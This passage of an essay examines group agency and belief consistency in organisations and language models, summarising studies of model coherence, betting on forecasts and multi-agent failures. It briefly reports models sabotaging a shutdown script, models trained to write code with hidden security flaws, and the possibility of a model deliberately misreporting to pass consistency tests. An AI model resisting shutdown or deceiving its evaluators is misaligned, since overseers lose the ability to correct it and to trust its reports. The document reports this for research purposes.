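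Whether a disorderly collective is an agent also affects who can be blamed for what it does. List repeats Pettit's example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the company was sloppy at every level, but the courts didn't seem to hold anyone sufficiently responsible. List thinks treating the company itself as responsible might have filled that gap. If a company could easily lose its agency through disorder, the worst-run companies would be the hardest to hold responsible. That is a practical reason to set the threshold for agency low, though it doesn't show that any particular company meets it.

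### Organisations with conflicting goals

Robert Sugden's critical notice of List and Pettit's book is titled *Must Group Agents Be Rational?* (2012). Researchers who study organisations had long been collecting evidence on how much inconsistency an organisation can tolerate, which is a closely related question.

Richard Cyert and James March (1963), in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*, describe a business as a coalition of people who want different things. The production department wants long, steady runs of the same product, while the sales department wants to give each customer whatever they ask for. Cyert and March found that firms rarely settle such conflicts and instead manage them in ways the book calls the quasi-resolution of conflict. Each department works on its own part of a problem toward its own goal. The firm looks for results that are good enough on each goal, which is easier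 than finding the best result on all of them. It also attends to its goals at different times, so it may keep production smooth until customers complain, then satisfy customers until costs rise.

Such a firm can still be highly predictable. Cyert and March modelled how one department of a large store, which had separate targets for sales and mark-up, set its prices. For standard items, the buyer divided the cost by 0.6 and rounded the result to the nearest price ending in 95 cents, so an item that cost $3.00 sold for $4.95. The model predicted about 95% of the prices to the penny in a sample of nearly 200 invoices.

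This is weaker evidence of agency than it may seem, because the predictions came from the department's rules of thumb. Someone could make them without attributing any belief or goal to the store, just as they could predict an alarm clock from its settings. The goals are more useful for explaining why the department switched rules when it was missing a target.

In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), Nils Brunsson studied organisations that depend on groups with incompatible demands, including Swedish local authorities. He argues that such an organisation can't satisfy everyone through its actions, so it satisfies some people by what it says, others by what it decides, and others by what it does. For example, a council might announce that it will cut traffic, adopt a plan for cycle lanes, and go on widening roads. Brunsson calls this hypocrisy but regards it as a normal way for organisations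 to survive. He later added that saying one thing can make it easier to do the opposite, because the talk partly satisfies those who oppose the action. An observer who knew this would predict the council's actions better than one who relied on its announcements.

Brunsson's organisations may not have inconsistent attitudes. The council may have a single consistent goal, to keep everyone's support, and the announcement may never have expressed an intention. Cyert and March's firms are a better example of inconsistency, because both conflicting goals guide what the firm does.

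Collectives can also manage conflicting goals more easily than contradictory beliefs. A firm that alternates between pursuing smooth production and satisfying customers makes some progress on both. It gets no similar benefit from assuming that a supplier is solvent one week and insolvent the next, because one of those assumptions is wrong. The organisational studies therefore show that a collective can act predictably for years on goals it can't fully achieve together, but they provide much less evidence about how it would fare with contradictory beliefs about the facts it acts on.

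### One divided agent or several agents

One could also describe Cyert and March's firm as two agents, a sales department and a production department, that share a building and a bank account. Each pursues its own goal sensibly. If that description is right, no single agent has both goals, so there is no inconsistent agent to explain.

Carol Rovane's account of agency helps to decide between these descriptions. In *The Bounds of Agency* (1998), she argues that an agent is distinguished by its commitment to overall rational unity. This means it is committed to bringing all of its attitudes together, working out what follows from them, resolving contradictions, ranking its goals, and acting on its view of what would be best, all things considered. An agent can fall short of this commitment and be inconsistent, but its inconsistency is then a failure by its own standards. Two people who disagree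 do not fail in this way, because neither is committed to making their beliefs consistent with the other's.

On Rovane's view, the number of human bodies doesn't determine the number of agents. Several people can deliberate together so thoroughly that they form one agent, and one human being can contain several, as she thinks may happen in cases of multiple personality. A group agent may also take up only part of its members' lives. She disagrees with List and Pettit, who hold that people remain separate agents whatever groups they belong to.

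On Rovane's account, the journal's committee could be one agent or three. If the editors have agreed only to count votes, and none of them thinks it matters whether the results fit together, they are three agents with a voting arrangement. If they accept that the committee has to reconcile its policies, and they keep trying to do so, they form one agent that hasn't yet succeeded. Pettit and Rovane could therefore agree about the committee, since both consider how it treats the standard it breaks. They differ over the robot, which is an agent for Pettit but lacks the commitment that Rovane describes.

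An agent can be committed to overall unity even if it won't fully achieve it. The commitment therefore doesn't require ideal rationality, which no agent with a large memory can achieve. An agent could show the commitment by dealing with conflicts as they come up, without searching its whole memory for them.

Such a commitment is hard to observe while the conflicting attitudes stay apart. While Lewis kept his beliefs about the street and the railway separate, an observer might have suspected that two believers were taking turns. But he changed his mind as soon as he considered them together, whereas two separate agents would more likely have argued or agreed to differ. This suggests testing a collective by bringing its conflicting attitudes together and seeing whether it treats the conflict as an error to correct or as a difference of opinion.

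### Do the members explain everything?

Lars Moen doubts that there are any group agents. List and Pettit defend group agents by appealing to the discursive dilemma, in which a group that wants consistent attitudes must sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject. Two groups whose members have identical views can also reach different conclusions if they use different procedures. List and Pettit infer that we can't understand such groups just by looking at their members.

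Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, replies that the standard of consistency has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading requires only that the group's attitudes are consistent, while the strong reading requires the group itself to control how it forms them, independently of its members. Only meeting the strong reading gives us a reason to add a group agent to our explanations. A committee that always adopts its chair's opinions can be perfectly consistent, but we can predict its opinions from the chair's alone.

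Whether a group is rational is thus a separate question from whether its attitudes reduce to those of its members. The journal also shows this, because its policies are inconsistent even though each one is what most of the editors voted for. A group may have no attitudes beyond its members' whether or not it is consistent.

Moen's main objection is that List and Pettit assume members will vote sincerely. Moen points out that people often have a reason to misreport their views on questions they care less about, to get the group answer they want on questions they care about more. The purchasing system would be open to such misreporting if it decided by premises, because sincere votes would then approve a supplier that all three subagents oppose. To be safe, each subagent might vote against the supplier on every test.

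| | Finances sound | Security adequate | Deliveries reliable | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subagents who believe it | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | None |
| Subagents who vote for it | None | None | None | Not put to a vote |
| What the system records | No | No | No | No |

The system's record is now consistent, but none of the subagents believes it. An observer who treated the system as a rational agent that responds to evidence would wrongly conclude that it had found strong evidence against the supplier on all three counts. She could correct this mistake only by looking at what the subagents wanted. Moen argues that no voting procedure can guarantee sincerity in general, and that the remedies List and Pettit suggest are unlikely to work in practice.

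This objection depends on the members caring about the result, as most people on committees do. A subagent might not care, particularly if it is told to judge a supplier's security accurately and never learns what the judgment is for. Developers could therefore remove much of the opportunity for tactical voting by giving each test to a different subagent, but they would lose the benefit of several opinions on each test.

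A simpler objection would remain, that the group agent is unnecessary, because the subagents' answers and the coordinator's code together explain everything the system records. Someone who believes in group agents can reply that a person's neurons and surroundings also explain everything the person does, and we don't conclude that people have no beliefs. But nobody can predict a person neuron by neuron, whereas it is easy to predict a committee of three from what its members think and want. Predicting a system from its parts would be much harder with hundreds of subagents and many thousands of stored claims. If group agents are real only where we can't do without them, whether a system is an agent could depend on how well its observers can keep track of its parts. An interpretivist may be able to accept that, but it is awkward for List, who wants agency to be a fact about the system.

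In a 2014 paper, Pettit distinguishes three ways of treating group agents as fictions, and rejects all of them. Some people think that talk of group agents is only a metaphor. Others think the agency belongs to one or more individuals, on whose behalf the group is said to act. Others, like Moen, think we can explain the social world without group agents. Pettit's realism rests on functionalism, which he takes to imply that a group is an agent if it forms beliefs and goals and acts on them, even though its members carry out every step.

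In later work, Pettit (2023) distinguishes five elements of group agency. A group agent must be flexible in pursuing its purposes, and its members must acquiesce in this. They must also authorise a voice for the group and construct what it says. Finally, the group must be able to commit itself. Commitment is probably the hardest element to explain in terms of individual members. In four years the journal may have three new editors who never voted for the price freeze, but subscribers will still hold the journal to its promise.

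*Groups as fictional agents* (Moen, 2023) accepts that group agency can be a useful fiction but maintains that the real agents are individuals. If a journal's new editors keep a promise it made to subscribers before they took over, Moen could say that they do so for reasons of their own, such as fear of losing subscribers. Moen and those who think groups are real agents can still agree that subscribers should address a complaint to the journal, though they disagree about whether the journal is an agent.

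### Four versions of the purchasing system

Suppose first that the contradiction is dormant. The shared store contains two entries, one claiming that a supplier's finances are sound and the other that they are not. The supplier stopped trading two years ago, and no process reads either entry. The contradiction doesn't affect anything the system does, so Pettit, Tollefsen and List have no reason to deny that the system is an agent. Rovane's account requires only that the system be committed to reconciling the claims if they came up. The system probably doesn't even hold contradictory beliefs, since entries that no process would use are just text. That would change if the supplier came back with a new bid and two processes each found a different entry.

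In a second version, the contradiction produces opposed actions. One process relies on the favourable entry and places an order every morning, and another relies on the unfavourable entry and cancels it every afternoon. An observer can't predict what the system will do about this supplier by attributing either belief to it, and would do better to learn when each process runs. That means treating the system as a mechanism on this subject. Unlike Cyert and March's firm, the system gains nothing by alternating, because it never receives any parts and may have to pay cancellation fees. It has fallen below the local threshold for a belief about the supplier's finances, but it may still be an agent in its dealings with other suppliers.

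If the processes disagreed in this way about the approval rule, an observer would need the timetable to predict almost anything the system did. The system could not then qualify as an agent on Pettit's grounds of consistent behaviour. It could still be an agent if it recognised the disagreement when someone pointed it out, but only if this recognition affected what it did next.

The third system still holds both entries, but its coordinator has marked them as conflicting and tells anyone who asks that it can't resolve the conflict until the supplier publishes its accounts in March. The system resembles Pettit's committee but may be more rational, because it has a good reason to wait. Picking one entry at random would make the store consistent but no more accurate.

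How much this acknowledgement matters depends on what the rest of the system does before March. If it stops paying the supplier in advance and checks the accounts when they appear, the acknowledgement is part of how it manages its beliefs. If the orders and cancellations continue as before, the mark is only another entry in the store. A language model can easily apologise for an inconsistency when a user complains, so a test of whether the whole system has acknowledged it must check whether processes that took no part in that conversation also behave differently.

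The fourth system has split into two stable parts, each consistent. For a year, the part that places orders has assumed the supplier's finances are sound, while the part that sets payment terms has assumed they are not. Each part updates its own claims when it gets new evidence, but neither reads the other's claims.

Suppose the system makes 1,000 decisions a month, and 100 of them depend on these finances, 60 about orders and 40 about payment terms. The two parts agree on everything else. If an observer can predict every decision once she knows which beliefs guide it, the possible descriptions do as follows:

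| Description | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| One agent that believes the finances are sound | 960 |
| One agent that believes they are not sound | 940 |
| One agent with two fragments | 1,000 |
| Two agents | 1,000 |

Dividing the beliefs into two sets gives better predictions, but it doesn't show whether the sets belong to one agent or two. An interpretivist might count one agent because the parts agree on 900 of 1,000 decisions, but might count two if they agreed on only 100.

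Rovane's view gives another basis for deciding whether the system is one agent or two. Suppose an engineer lets each part read the other's claims. If the system then treats the conflict as a mistake, rechecks the accounts and settles on one answer, it was a single agent with fragmented beliefs. If each part just records the other's claims and carries on, or bargains with the other part over particular orders, there are two agents, and neither is inconsistent.

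Enactivists, who explain agency by how a system maintains itself, might count agents differently. One such proposal identifies a group agent by the processes that sustain it, where the whole group would run down or fail if any of them stopped. If one part of the company can't place orders until the other sets payment terms, and the other has no terms to set unless the first places orders, the two parts may belong to one agent even though they never reconcile their beliefs.

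The answer matters to the supplier, which has received an order on the usual terms from one part and a demand for a bank guarantee from the other. If both came from one agent, the supplier can complain that the agent went back on its word, whereas two agents may each have kept theirs. Being treated as two agents would suit the company, but it let both parts write to suppliers in its name. List holds that people can be responsible for what an AI system does if they authorised, designed or knowingly operated it. The company's managers at least authorised it, however many agents there were.

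## Do single language models meet the minimum?

The three editors of Pettit's journal each have beliefs, whether or not their committee does, but the subagents in the purchasing system may have none. If they have none, two subagents that report opposite things about a supplier don't disagree as two editors do, and only the system as a whole could have a belief about the supplier.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It assigns a probability to each token that could come next, picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of text, which is called pre-training. They then fine-tune it, usually by adjusting it towards answers that people rate highly.

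Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that training a model to predict text doesn't rule out its having beliefs. They say that critics who think it does confuse the goal of a system's training with the way the system reaches it. Natural selection favoured humans who left descendants, yet humans keep track of the truth about many things because it helps them survive. A model could likewise keep track of the truth because it helps the model predict text.

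### Four criteria for a belief-like state

Researchers can test whether a person thinks p more likely than q by letting her choose between a dollar if p is true and a dollar if q is true. A model can't receive the dollar and may have no desire for it. But researchers can read and change every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the model for a representation of truth, meaning some way the model marks a sentence as true or false and then uses that mark in producing text. One tool for this is a probe, a small separate program that receives only the numbers the model computes while processing a sentence and uses them to estimate whether the model treats the sentence as true.

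They set four criteria, and a representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: on subjects where the model ought to know the answers, it mostly marks true sentences as true and false ones as false.
- *Coherence*: the marks are consistent "or near enough", survive rewording, and extend to combinations such as "p and q".
- *Uniformity*: the model marks truth in the same way for sentences about cities, numbers and anything else.
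- *Use*: the model relies on the marks when it produces text.

Accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe tracks truth. Two computer scientists, Azaria and Mitchell, built probes that separated true sentences from false ones with over 80% accuracy, but their sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth in simple sentences but not in negative ones. Coherence alone is no better evidence, because a probe could instead track what most Westerners believe, which may be about as consistent as truth.

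Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal mark by changing the mark and checking whether the model's behavior changes. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella on a rainy day, and a researcher then shifts its mark for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends holding up a newspaper, it was relying on that mark. Such an experiment gives much better evidence of belief than the model's statement that umbrellas work.

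Herrmann and Levinstein don't say how much coherence is enough. They observe that people aren't perfectly coherent either, and hold that the more coherent a representation is, the more sense it makes to call it belief-like. Their criterion is about the marks at one time, whereas Cherniak's condition is about what a believer would do with an inconsistency. A model that readily corrects conflicting marks once they come up together clearly satisfies Cherniak's condition, even if it has many of them. It's less clear that a model with nearly consistent marks does so if it has no tendency to correct the remaining conflicts.

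Uniformity seems the least important of the four for having beliefs, because a model that recorded truth differently for each subject could still act sensibly on all of them. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a practical requirement that makes beliefs easier for researchers to read. They also report some weak evidence that models lack it, from experiments in which the internal pattern for truth differed between affirmative and negative sentences about cities.

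### Which models ought to be consistent?

In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether a language model is more like a toaster or a person with contradictory beliefs. They call the toaster arational, because no rules of rationality apply to it, and the person irrational, for breaking rules that do apply.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a language model that has had only pre-training has no beliefs, even if its internal states represent the world. The standard for belief is truth. If someone believes he is the head chef of a French restaurant and he isn't, his belief is defective, though there would be nothing wrong with just imagining it. The model's internal states are judged instead by how well they help to predict the training text. A false but simple picture of the world would meet that standard if it predicted the text better than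 a true one. Such a model also shouldn't be consistent, since the text it has to predict is full of contradictions.

Fine-tuning can change this by rewarding a model for truthful answers. The model's states then serve truth as well as prediction, so a contradiction among them counts as a fault. Hofweber and colleagues think the same may hold for models that receive images from a camera, and for models whose developers chose the training text because it was true, but not for models whose training text merely happens to be true.

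The argument is weakest where it links fine-tuning to truth. As Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, human raters reward what they believe to be true. Raters also reward answers they like, and Herrmann and Levinstein say such training makes models better at telling users what they want to hear. If belief required aiming at truth, it would be hard to say how much of a model's training had to aim at it.

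The two papers imply different verdicts on a pre-trained model whose marks met all four criteria. Cherniak's argument supports counting the marks as beliefs, because Holmes can predict where his opponent will run as long as her states guide her actions in the right way, whatever process produced them. The purpose of a state matters more for deciding whether a contradiction is the model's own failure or a faithful copy of someone else's. Both papers allow that the models companies deploy, nearly all of which have been fine-tuned, could have beliefs.

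Interpretivists can attribute beliefs to a model without examining its internal states. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) starts from a recent version of this view by the philosophers Goldstein and Lederman. David Chalmers uses "quasi-belief" for a state that a system's behaviour allows us to interpret as a belief, whether or not it really is one. Tests that look only at what models write and choose can show at most that they have quasi-beliefs, though that may be enough for Cherniak's conditions.

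### A coin-toss answer and a contradiction

A program selects each of a model's tokens partly at random, so the model can answer "yes" to a question in one conversation and "no" in the next. Whether this is a contradiction depends on what the token probabilities mean.

Hofweber and colleagues use them to define a model's credence, or strength of belief. One asks the model "Is it the case that p?" and adds up the probabilities of every way of agreeing, such as "yes" and "indeed", to get as(p). The probabilities of every way of disagreeing give ds(p). Evasive answers don't count, so the credence is

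cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Suppose we ask a model whether a supplier's finances are sound, and it has a 63% probability of agreeing, 27% of disagreeing and 10% of evading the question. Excluding evasions, its credence is 63/90, or 70%. Of every 20 direct answers, on average 14 will be "yes" and six "no", which is exactly the mixture that one coherent credence would produce.

Finding an incoherent credence also requires asking about the opposite claim. The table gives invented results for a model that answers each question 20 times.

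| "Yes" to "Are the finances sound?" | "Yes" to "Are they unsound?" | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | A firm belief |
| 14 | 6 | A coherent credence of 70% |
| 14 | 13 | Credences that add up to 135% |
| 19 | 19 | A stable contradiction, or a habit of saying "yes" |
| 20 as a buyer, 0 as an auditor | 0 as a buyer, 20 as an auditor | Two fragments, each consistent |

The variation in the second row can matter even though the model's credence is coherent. A person who is 70% confident that the finances are sound says that they probably are, rather than flatly asserting it in 14 conversations and flatly denying it in six. If the purchasing system places or cancels an order based on one such answer, an observer can't predict what it will do about this supplier, and the system may fall below the local threshold. Random variation can thus destroy a belief without being a contradiction.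 The last two rows show the reverse, because an observer who knows which question or role the model will get can predict its answer, and can expect the conflict to persist.

As Hofweber and colleagues point out, the definition also fails for any model that has learned to lie, because it measures what a model reveals when asked.

### Twenty answers to one question

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why a model with settled views can still vary its answers. The first is ambiguity. In an experiment the paper describes, models told to solve a series of problems and also allow a shutdown often sabotaged the shutdown script, which looked like a wish to survive. The sabotage largely disappeared when other researchers made it clear that shutdown took priority over the problems. The second reason is indifference. Models forced to choose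 which country's citizens to save pick each country some of the time, but when a later study added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 questions that are short, clear, and either high-stakes or easy to answer. In one of them, the user has had four beers in two hours, feels fine, and wants to hear that it's all right to drive home. Each model answered every question 20 times and could reason or say that it had no view. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then sorted the answers into groups, putting two answers in different groups if no single agent could sincerely endorse both.

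The score is the entropy of the groups, converted into an effective number of positions. Twenty answers that agree count as one position, an even split between two groups counts as two, and a single dissenting answer among 20 gives about 1.2. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, up to Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, averaged 1.06. All 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model.

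Models that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow data did much worse. Researchers train these "model organisms" to misbehave so that they can study how misbehaviour arises. One, based on GPT-4.1, had learned to write code with hidden security flaws. Its average entropy corresponds to about 2.4 positions per question, and when asked 20 times to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities. A second was trained on harmless-looking facts that together fit the biography of Adolf Hitler. Asked who it was, it often said it was the chancellor of Germany, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign that it had adopted Hitler's persona. But it was just as likely to name Hitler when the user asked "Who am I?"

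Attributing to this second model a false belief about its identity is therefore a poor way to predict its answers. It is more accurate to say that it brings up Hitler in reply to all sorts of questions and has no belief about who it is. Yet it solved 95% of a set of school mathematics problems, slightly more than the original GPT-4.1. Its failure is limited to some subjects, though important ones. The insecure-code model is a less clear case, because its mathematics score also fell, from 94% to 78%.

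Graham and colleagues tried several remedies. Adding written reasoning to the training examples helped, but the models remained much less consistent than the original. Mixing ordinary data into the training of two politically slanted models fully restored their consistency. This suggests that narrow training causes much of the loss, though they ran only a few trials.

A low score is easier to get than it may seem. Many of the questions concern things that developers train models to answer in a fixed way, and Graham and colleagues accept that this may favour the standard models. Twenty samples will also miss rare answers. More importantly for minimal rationality, the method can't detect a model that always answers "yes" to both p and not-p, because the model takes a single position on each question. A smaller test used 20 factual questions, put neutrally, with the promise of a reward or with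 a threat. The results were similar, but this test also kept the underlying question the same.

Contradictions between different questions may be more common. In research that Graham and colleagues summarise, Ajayi and colleagues took cases where a model preferred one option to another, then improved the preferred option. The model should still have preferred it, but models at every level of capability often didn't. Repeating the original question would not reveal this conflict among preferences.

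### Do models act on the probabilities they state?

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, asked seven models from 2024 and 2025 to bet on their own forecasts. The questions came from the forecasting site Metaculus and opened after the models' training data ended. In their example, forecasters gave a 45.4% chance that one of three AI companies would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. A model that thinks the chance is higher should bet on "yes". Under the standard rule for making money grow in the long run, a model with $100 that puts the chance at 55.4% should bet (0.554 − 0.454)/(1 − 0.454) of its money, or about $18.

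The models often bet on the wrong side given their own stated probabilities. No model's bets matched those probabilities more than 79% of the time in any setting, and the GPT models bet against theirs in most cases. The stronger models made these errors even though they can work out a bet. Six of the seven always picked the right side when offered unfair odds on a fair coin toss.

The models saw the market price only when betting, but it would justify a bet against their own forecast only if it moved their estimate past the price. If a model believes there is a 70% chance, sees a price of 50% and moves to 60%, it should still bet on "yes", only less. Random variation is a better explanation when the model's estimate is already close to the price, because a tiny change then reverses the correct side. But it doesn't fit well with the rest of the evidence. Pal and colleagues gave the models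 two different betting goals, and the direction of each model's bets correlated at 85% to 90% between them, so something stable other than the stated probability was guiding the bets. If a model usually bets against its forecasts, an observer would predict its bets better by expecting the opposite of what the forecasts imply.

Models look better on a less demanding test. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of patients and asked in one conversation for the probability of a condition. In a separate conversation, the model had to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They then asked whether any set of goals would make sense of the decisions given the stated probabilities, rather than assuming a goal such as making money. They also allowed for some randomness in the decisions, so they were looking for a nearly rational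 agent, much like Cherniak's, who takes some of the appropriate actions.

Any such agent has to pass two tests. First, its decisions mustn't contain information about the patient that its stated probability leaves out. Suppose a model gives 100 patients the same 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses it in 20 of them. If 12 of those 20 have the disease, compared with 18 of the other 80, the model was distinguishing between patients it had given the same probability. Second, its choices must shift towards actions that suit sick patients as its stated probability of disease rises.

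Yamin and colleagues ran four models (GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout) on four diagnostic tasks. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, but mostly by a small margin. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting a patient's condition by 15% on average for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the other three. By task, the reduction was largest for heart disease, at 16%, and only 2% for children with fever. On the second test, nine combinations clearly moved in the right direction, six were consistent with a weak move in that direction, and one, Llama on the fever task, clearly failed.

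They also checked whether the models' probabilities were consistent with each other. If a model states one chance of heart disease for smokers and another for non-smokers, its figure for patients whose smoking status it doesn't know should be the average of the two, weighted by how likely it thinks a patient is to smoke. The models usually missed this average by much more than a simple statistical program did, and the models that acted most consistently on their probabilities weren't reliably closer to it. A model can therefore do fairly well on Cherniak's condition about action while doing worse on his condition about consistency.

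The two studies used different models and tasks, which may explain part of the contrast between them. They also applied different standards. Pal and colleagues gave the model a goal, which it fails at if it bets against its own forecast, whereas Yamin and colleagues inferred the model's goals from its choices. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* also finds that stated probabilities are relatively good measures of belief, especially in highly capable models. But passing these tests doesn't establish that a model holds the belief it states, and Yamin and colleagues warn that a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass them while deliberately misreporting.

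A model's explanations raise the same problem as its probabilities. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) have models choose between two profiles with graded attributes to test whether their choices depend on the attribute they name as most important. If a subagent said it rejected suppliers over security but its choices followed price, those choices would be a better guide than its explanation to what it will do next.

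### Drawing conclusions from new evidence

Cherniak's remaining condition requires an agent to make some useful inferences, and one of the most useful is revising a probability when evidence arrives. Pal and colleagues showed models some of a patient's measurements, such as a glucose level, and derived a first probability of diabetes from how likely the model was to answer "true" rather than "false". They then revealed the other measurements and derived a second probability. They also asked how likely those other measurements would be with diabetes and without it. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities, determines what the second probability should be, given the first probability and these two likelihoods.

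For example, if the first probability is 40% and the new measurements are three times as likely with diabetes as without it, the second should be 67%. A model that drops to 30% is off by 37 percentage points, a squared error of about 0.13. The average squared error in the experiment was 0.06 for the most consistent model, Llama 3.1 8B, and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the other six. Every model except GPT-4o also predicted the actual diagnosis less accurately after receiving the new measurements.

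This is a serious failure of inference on one kind of problem, but it isn't strong evidence that the models lack beliefs. They had to answer with a single character, without writing out any reasoning. People who had to answer as quickly would also do badly, and Pal and colleagues note that human updating has systematic errors, such as neglecting how common a condition is. The result also shows only that several answers don't fit together, so the fault could lie in the model's view of how likely the measurements were rather than in its updating.

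Lack of skill is easy to mistake for inconsistency in such tests. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues object to testing consistency with questions that have known answers, because the result depends partly on whether the model can solve the problem. They instead check whether a model's belief after the conversation grows longer fits the belief it had before. By this measure, a subagent that misreads a balance sheet is consistent if it keeps to its misreading throughout.

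Models also have to respond when someone disputes their answers. Pal and colleagues asked models questions about code, facts, science and arithmetic, then challenged each answer, for instance by telling the model that it was wrong. A sensible believer should give up uncertain answers more readily than confident ones. Pal and colleagues scored how consistently models did this, from −1 (the reverse) to 1 (always). The table shows averages over the four subjects for the models they couldn't inspect directly.

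| Model | Correct answers it kept | Wrong answers it kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77% | 60% | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | 61% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 27% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67% | 52% | 0.56 |

Every model gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, which is some evidence that a challenge prompts them to correct mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest score but discriminated best between right and wrong answers, partly because it gave up all of its few wrong answers in arithmetic. It also abandoned 39% of its correct answers on average, although the challenge contained no new evidence. Ganapini's test for belief is whether a system tries to restore coherence after noticing a conflict. A model that gives way to anyone who objects restores agreement with the user, but may become inconsistent with everything else it has said.

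The scores depend heavily on how one measures confidence. For Llama's answers to factual questions, Pal and colleagues got a score of −0.89, which makes the model's behaviour look perverse, when they took confidence from the probabilities of single tokens. When they instead counted how many of 100 repeated answers agreed, the score was 0.64, which makes the same behaviour look fairly sensible. Some of the inconsistencies in this literature may therefore be artefacts of the measurement, as Pal and colleagues acknowledge.

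### Are more capable models more consistent?

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher, conjectured in 2023 that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. According to Graham and colleagues, Sohl-Dickstein and others later tested this in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), using multiple-choice, safety and coding tasks. The paper splits a model's error into a systematic part, which recurs every time, and a noisy part, which varies between attempts. It found that noise made up a larger share of the error as models grew and as they reasoned for longer.

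Noise can make up a larger share of a model's error even when the amount of noise falls. Suppose a small model has 40 units of systematic error and 10 of noise, while a large one has 4 of each. The share of noise rises from 20% to 50%, although the large model is more consistent from one attempt to the next and far more accurate. Graham and colleagues dispute the conclusion on similar grounds. They re-analysed the original data and found that most conventional measures of consistency supported the opposite view.

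The other results mostly favour capable models. Yamin and colleagues found the smallest gaps between statements and decisions in the strongest models they tested. In most of Pal and colleagues' experimental settings, models with better forecasts tended to bet more consistently, but Gemini 2.5 Pro updated its diabetes estimates less consistently than the much smaller Llama. With only seven models, neither pattern is strong evidence.

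On this evidence, a standard fine-tuned model is probably well above the global threshold within a single conversation. Its stated probabilities help predict its decisions, it usually takes the same position on clear questions, and it corrects some of its errors when challenged. Its failures look local, and some occur where human failures would not. A person who could explain Bayes' theorem and bet correctly on a coin would rarely make most of her bets against her own forecasts. An observer who wants to know which beliefs a model has must therefore test it on the subject in question, as Cherniak's account would suggest for a creature whose abilities are unfamiliar.

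### One model in many contexts

A company may run the same model in thousands of conversations at once. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a standard model keeps no memory from one conversation to the next, so every conversation starts from the same state. Within a conversation, the model can learn from the text. Their coherence criterion applies at a single time, and they leave open whether a model's beliefs must also cohere over time.

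In some ways, such a model resembles a collective. Suppose a model believes that a supplier fails exactly one of the three tests but doesn't know which, and picks one at random each time it answers. Each answer is consistent on its own. If a program takes three answers and records the majority view on each question, the chance that they name three different tests is 6/27, or 22%. The record then shows that the supplier passes every test and that the company shouldn't approve it. With 101 answers, the supplier passes any given test in about two-thirds of them, and the chance of this inconsistent record is over 99%.

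Taking the majority of several answers is a common way to reduce random error, but here it turns harmless variation into a lasting contradiction. List's calculations apply to this case better than to most committees, because he assumes that members judge independently and with the same probabilities, which is true of separate answers by one model to one prompt.

The comparison is also imperfect because an editor brings the same opinions to each meeting, whereas a model's answer may express an opinion that exists only while the model is writing it. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) studies this with a guessing game in which a model must secretly choose an item from a list and answer yes-or-no questions about it. The paper represents the hidden choice as a set of probabilities over the items, and distinguishes instability in that choice from contradictions among the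 model's answers. If someone ran the rest of the game several times after the model had said the item was a four-legged animal, the model might reveal a cat in one run and a horse in another. Neither run would contain a contradiction, but the model would not have settled on an item when it said it had.

Differences between contexts can also be systematic. Trhlik and colleagues, cited by Graham and colleagues, found that the values a model expresses depend heavily on the task it is doing. This pattern resembles Elga and Rayo's access table, with the prompt in place of the situation, and an observer can use it to make predictions. It is hard to tell whether such a model is one agent with fragments or several agents by Rovane's test, which is based on how the parts respond to each other. If someone pastes two conflicting answers into a new conversation, the model may well treat one of them as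 a mistake and explain why. But the correction lasts only for that conversation because the model itself hasn't changed, so the next user may get either answer. For the correction to last, a developer has to retrain the model, or something outside the model has to record the correction and show it to the model next time.

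## How much contradiction do systems of several language models carry?

A shared store can preserve a correction after the conversation that produced it ends, but it preserves mistakes just as well. A subagent that later reads a mistake may have no other information about the matter. It is hard to say how many contradictions build up this way in practice, because researchers have mostly counted failed tasks rather than contradictory claims.

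### Where the contradictions come from

Subagents often work from different documents. In the purchasing system, one might read a supplier's annual report while another reads a lawsuit against it, and each could reach a sensible conclusion that the other's evidence would overturn. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 2,500 runs in which agents with separate private files had to work or bargain with each other. The agents ran on recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In one legal task, an agent wrote that nobody had provided an expert's report or a spreadsheet of sales data, although other agents that it hadn't contacted held both. The claim was false, and in a shared store it would also have caused a contradiction as soon as another agent recorded what the spreadsheet contained.

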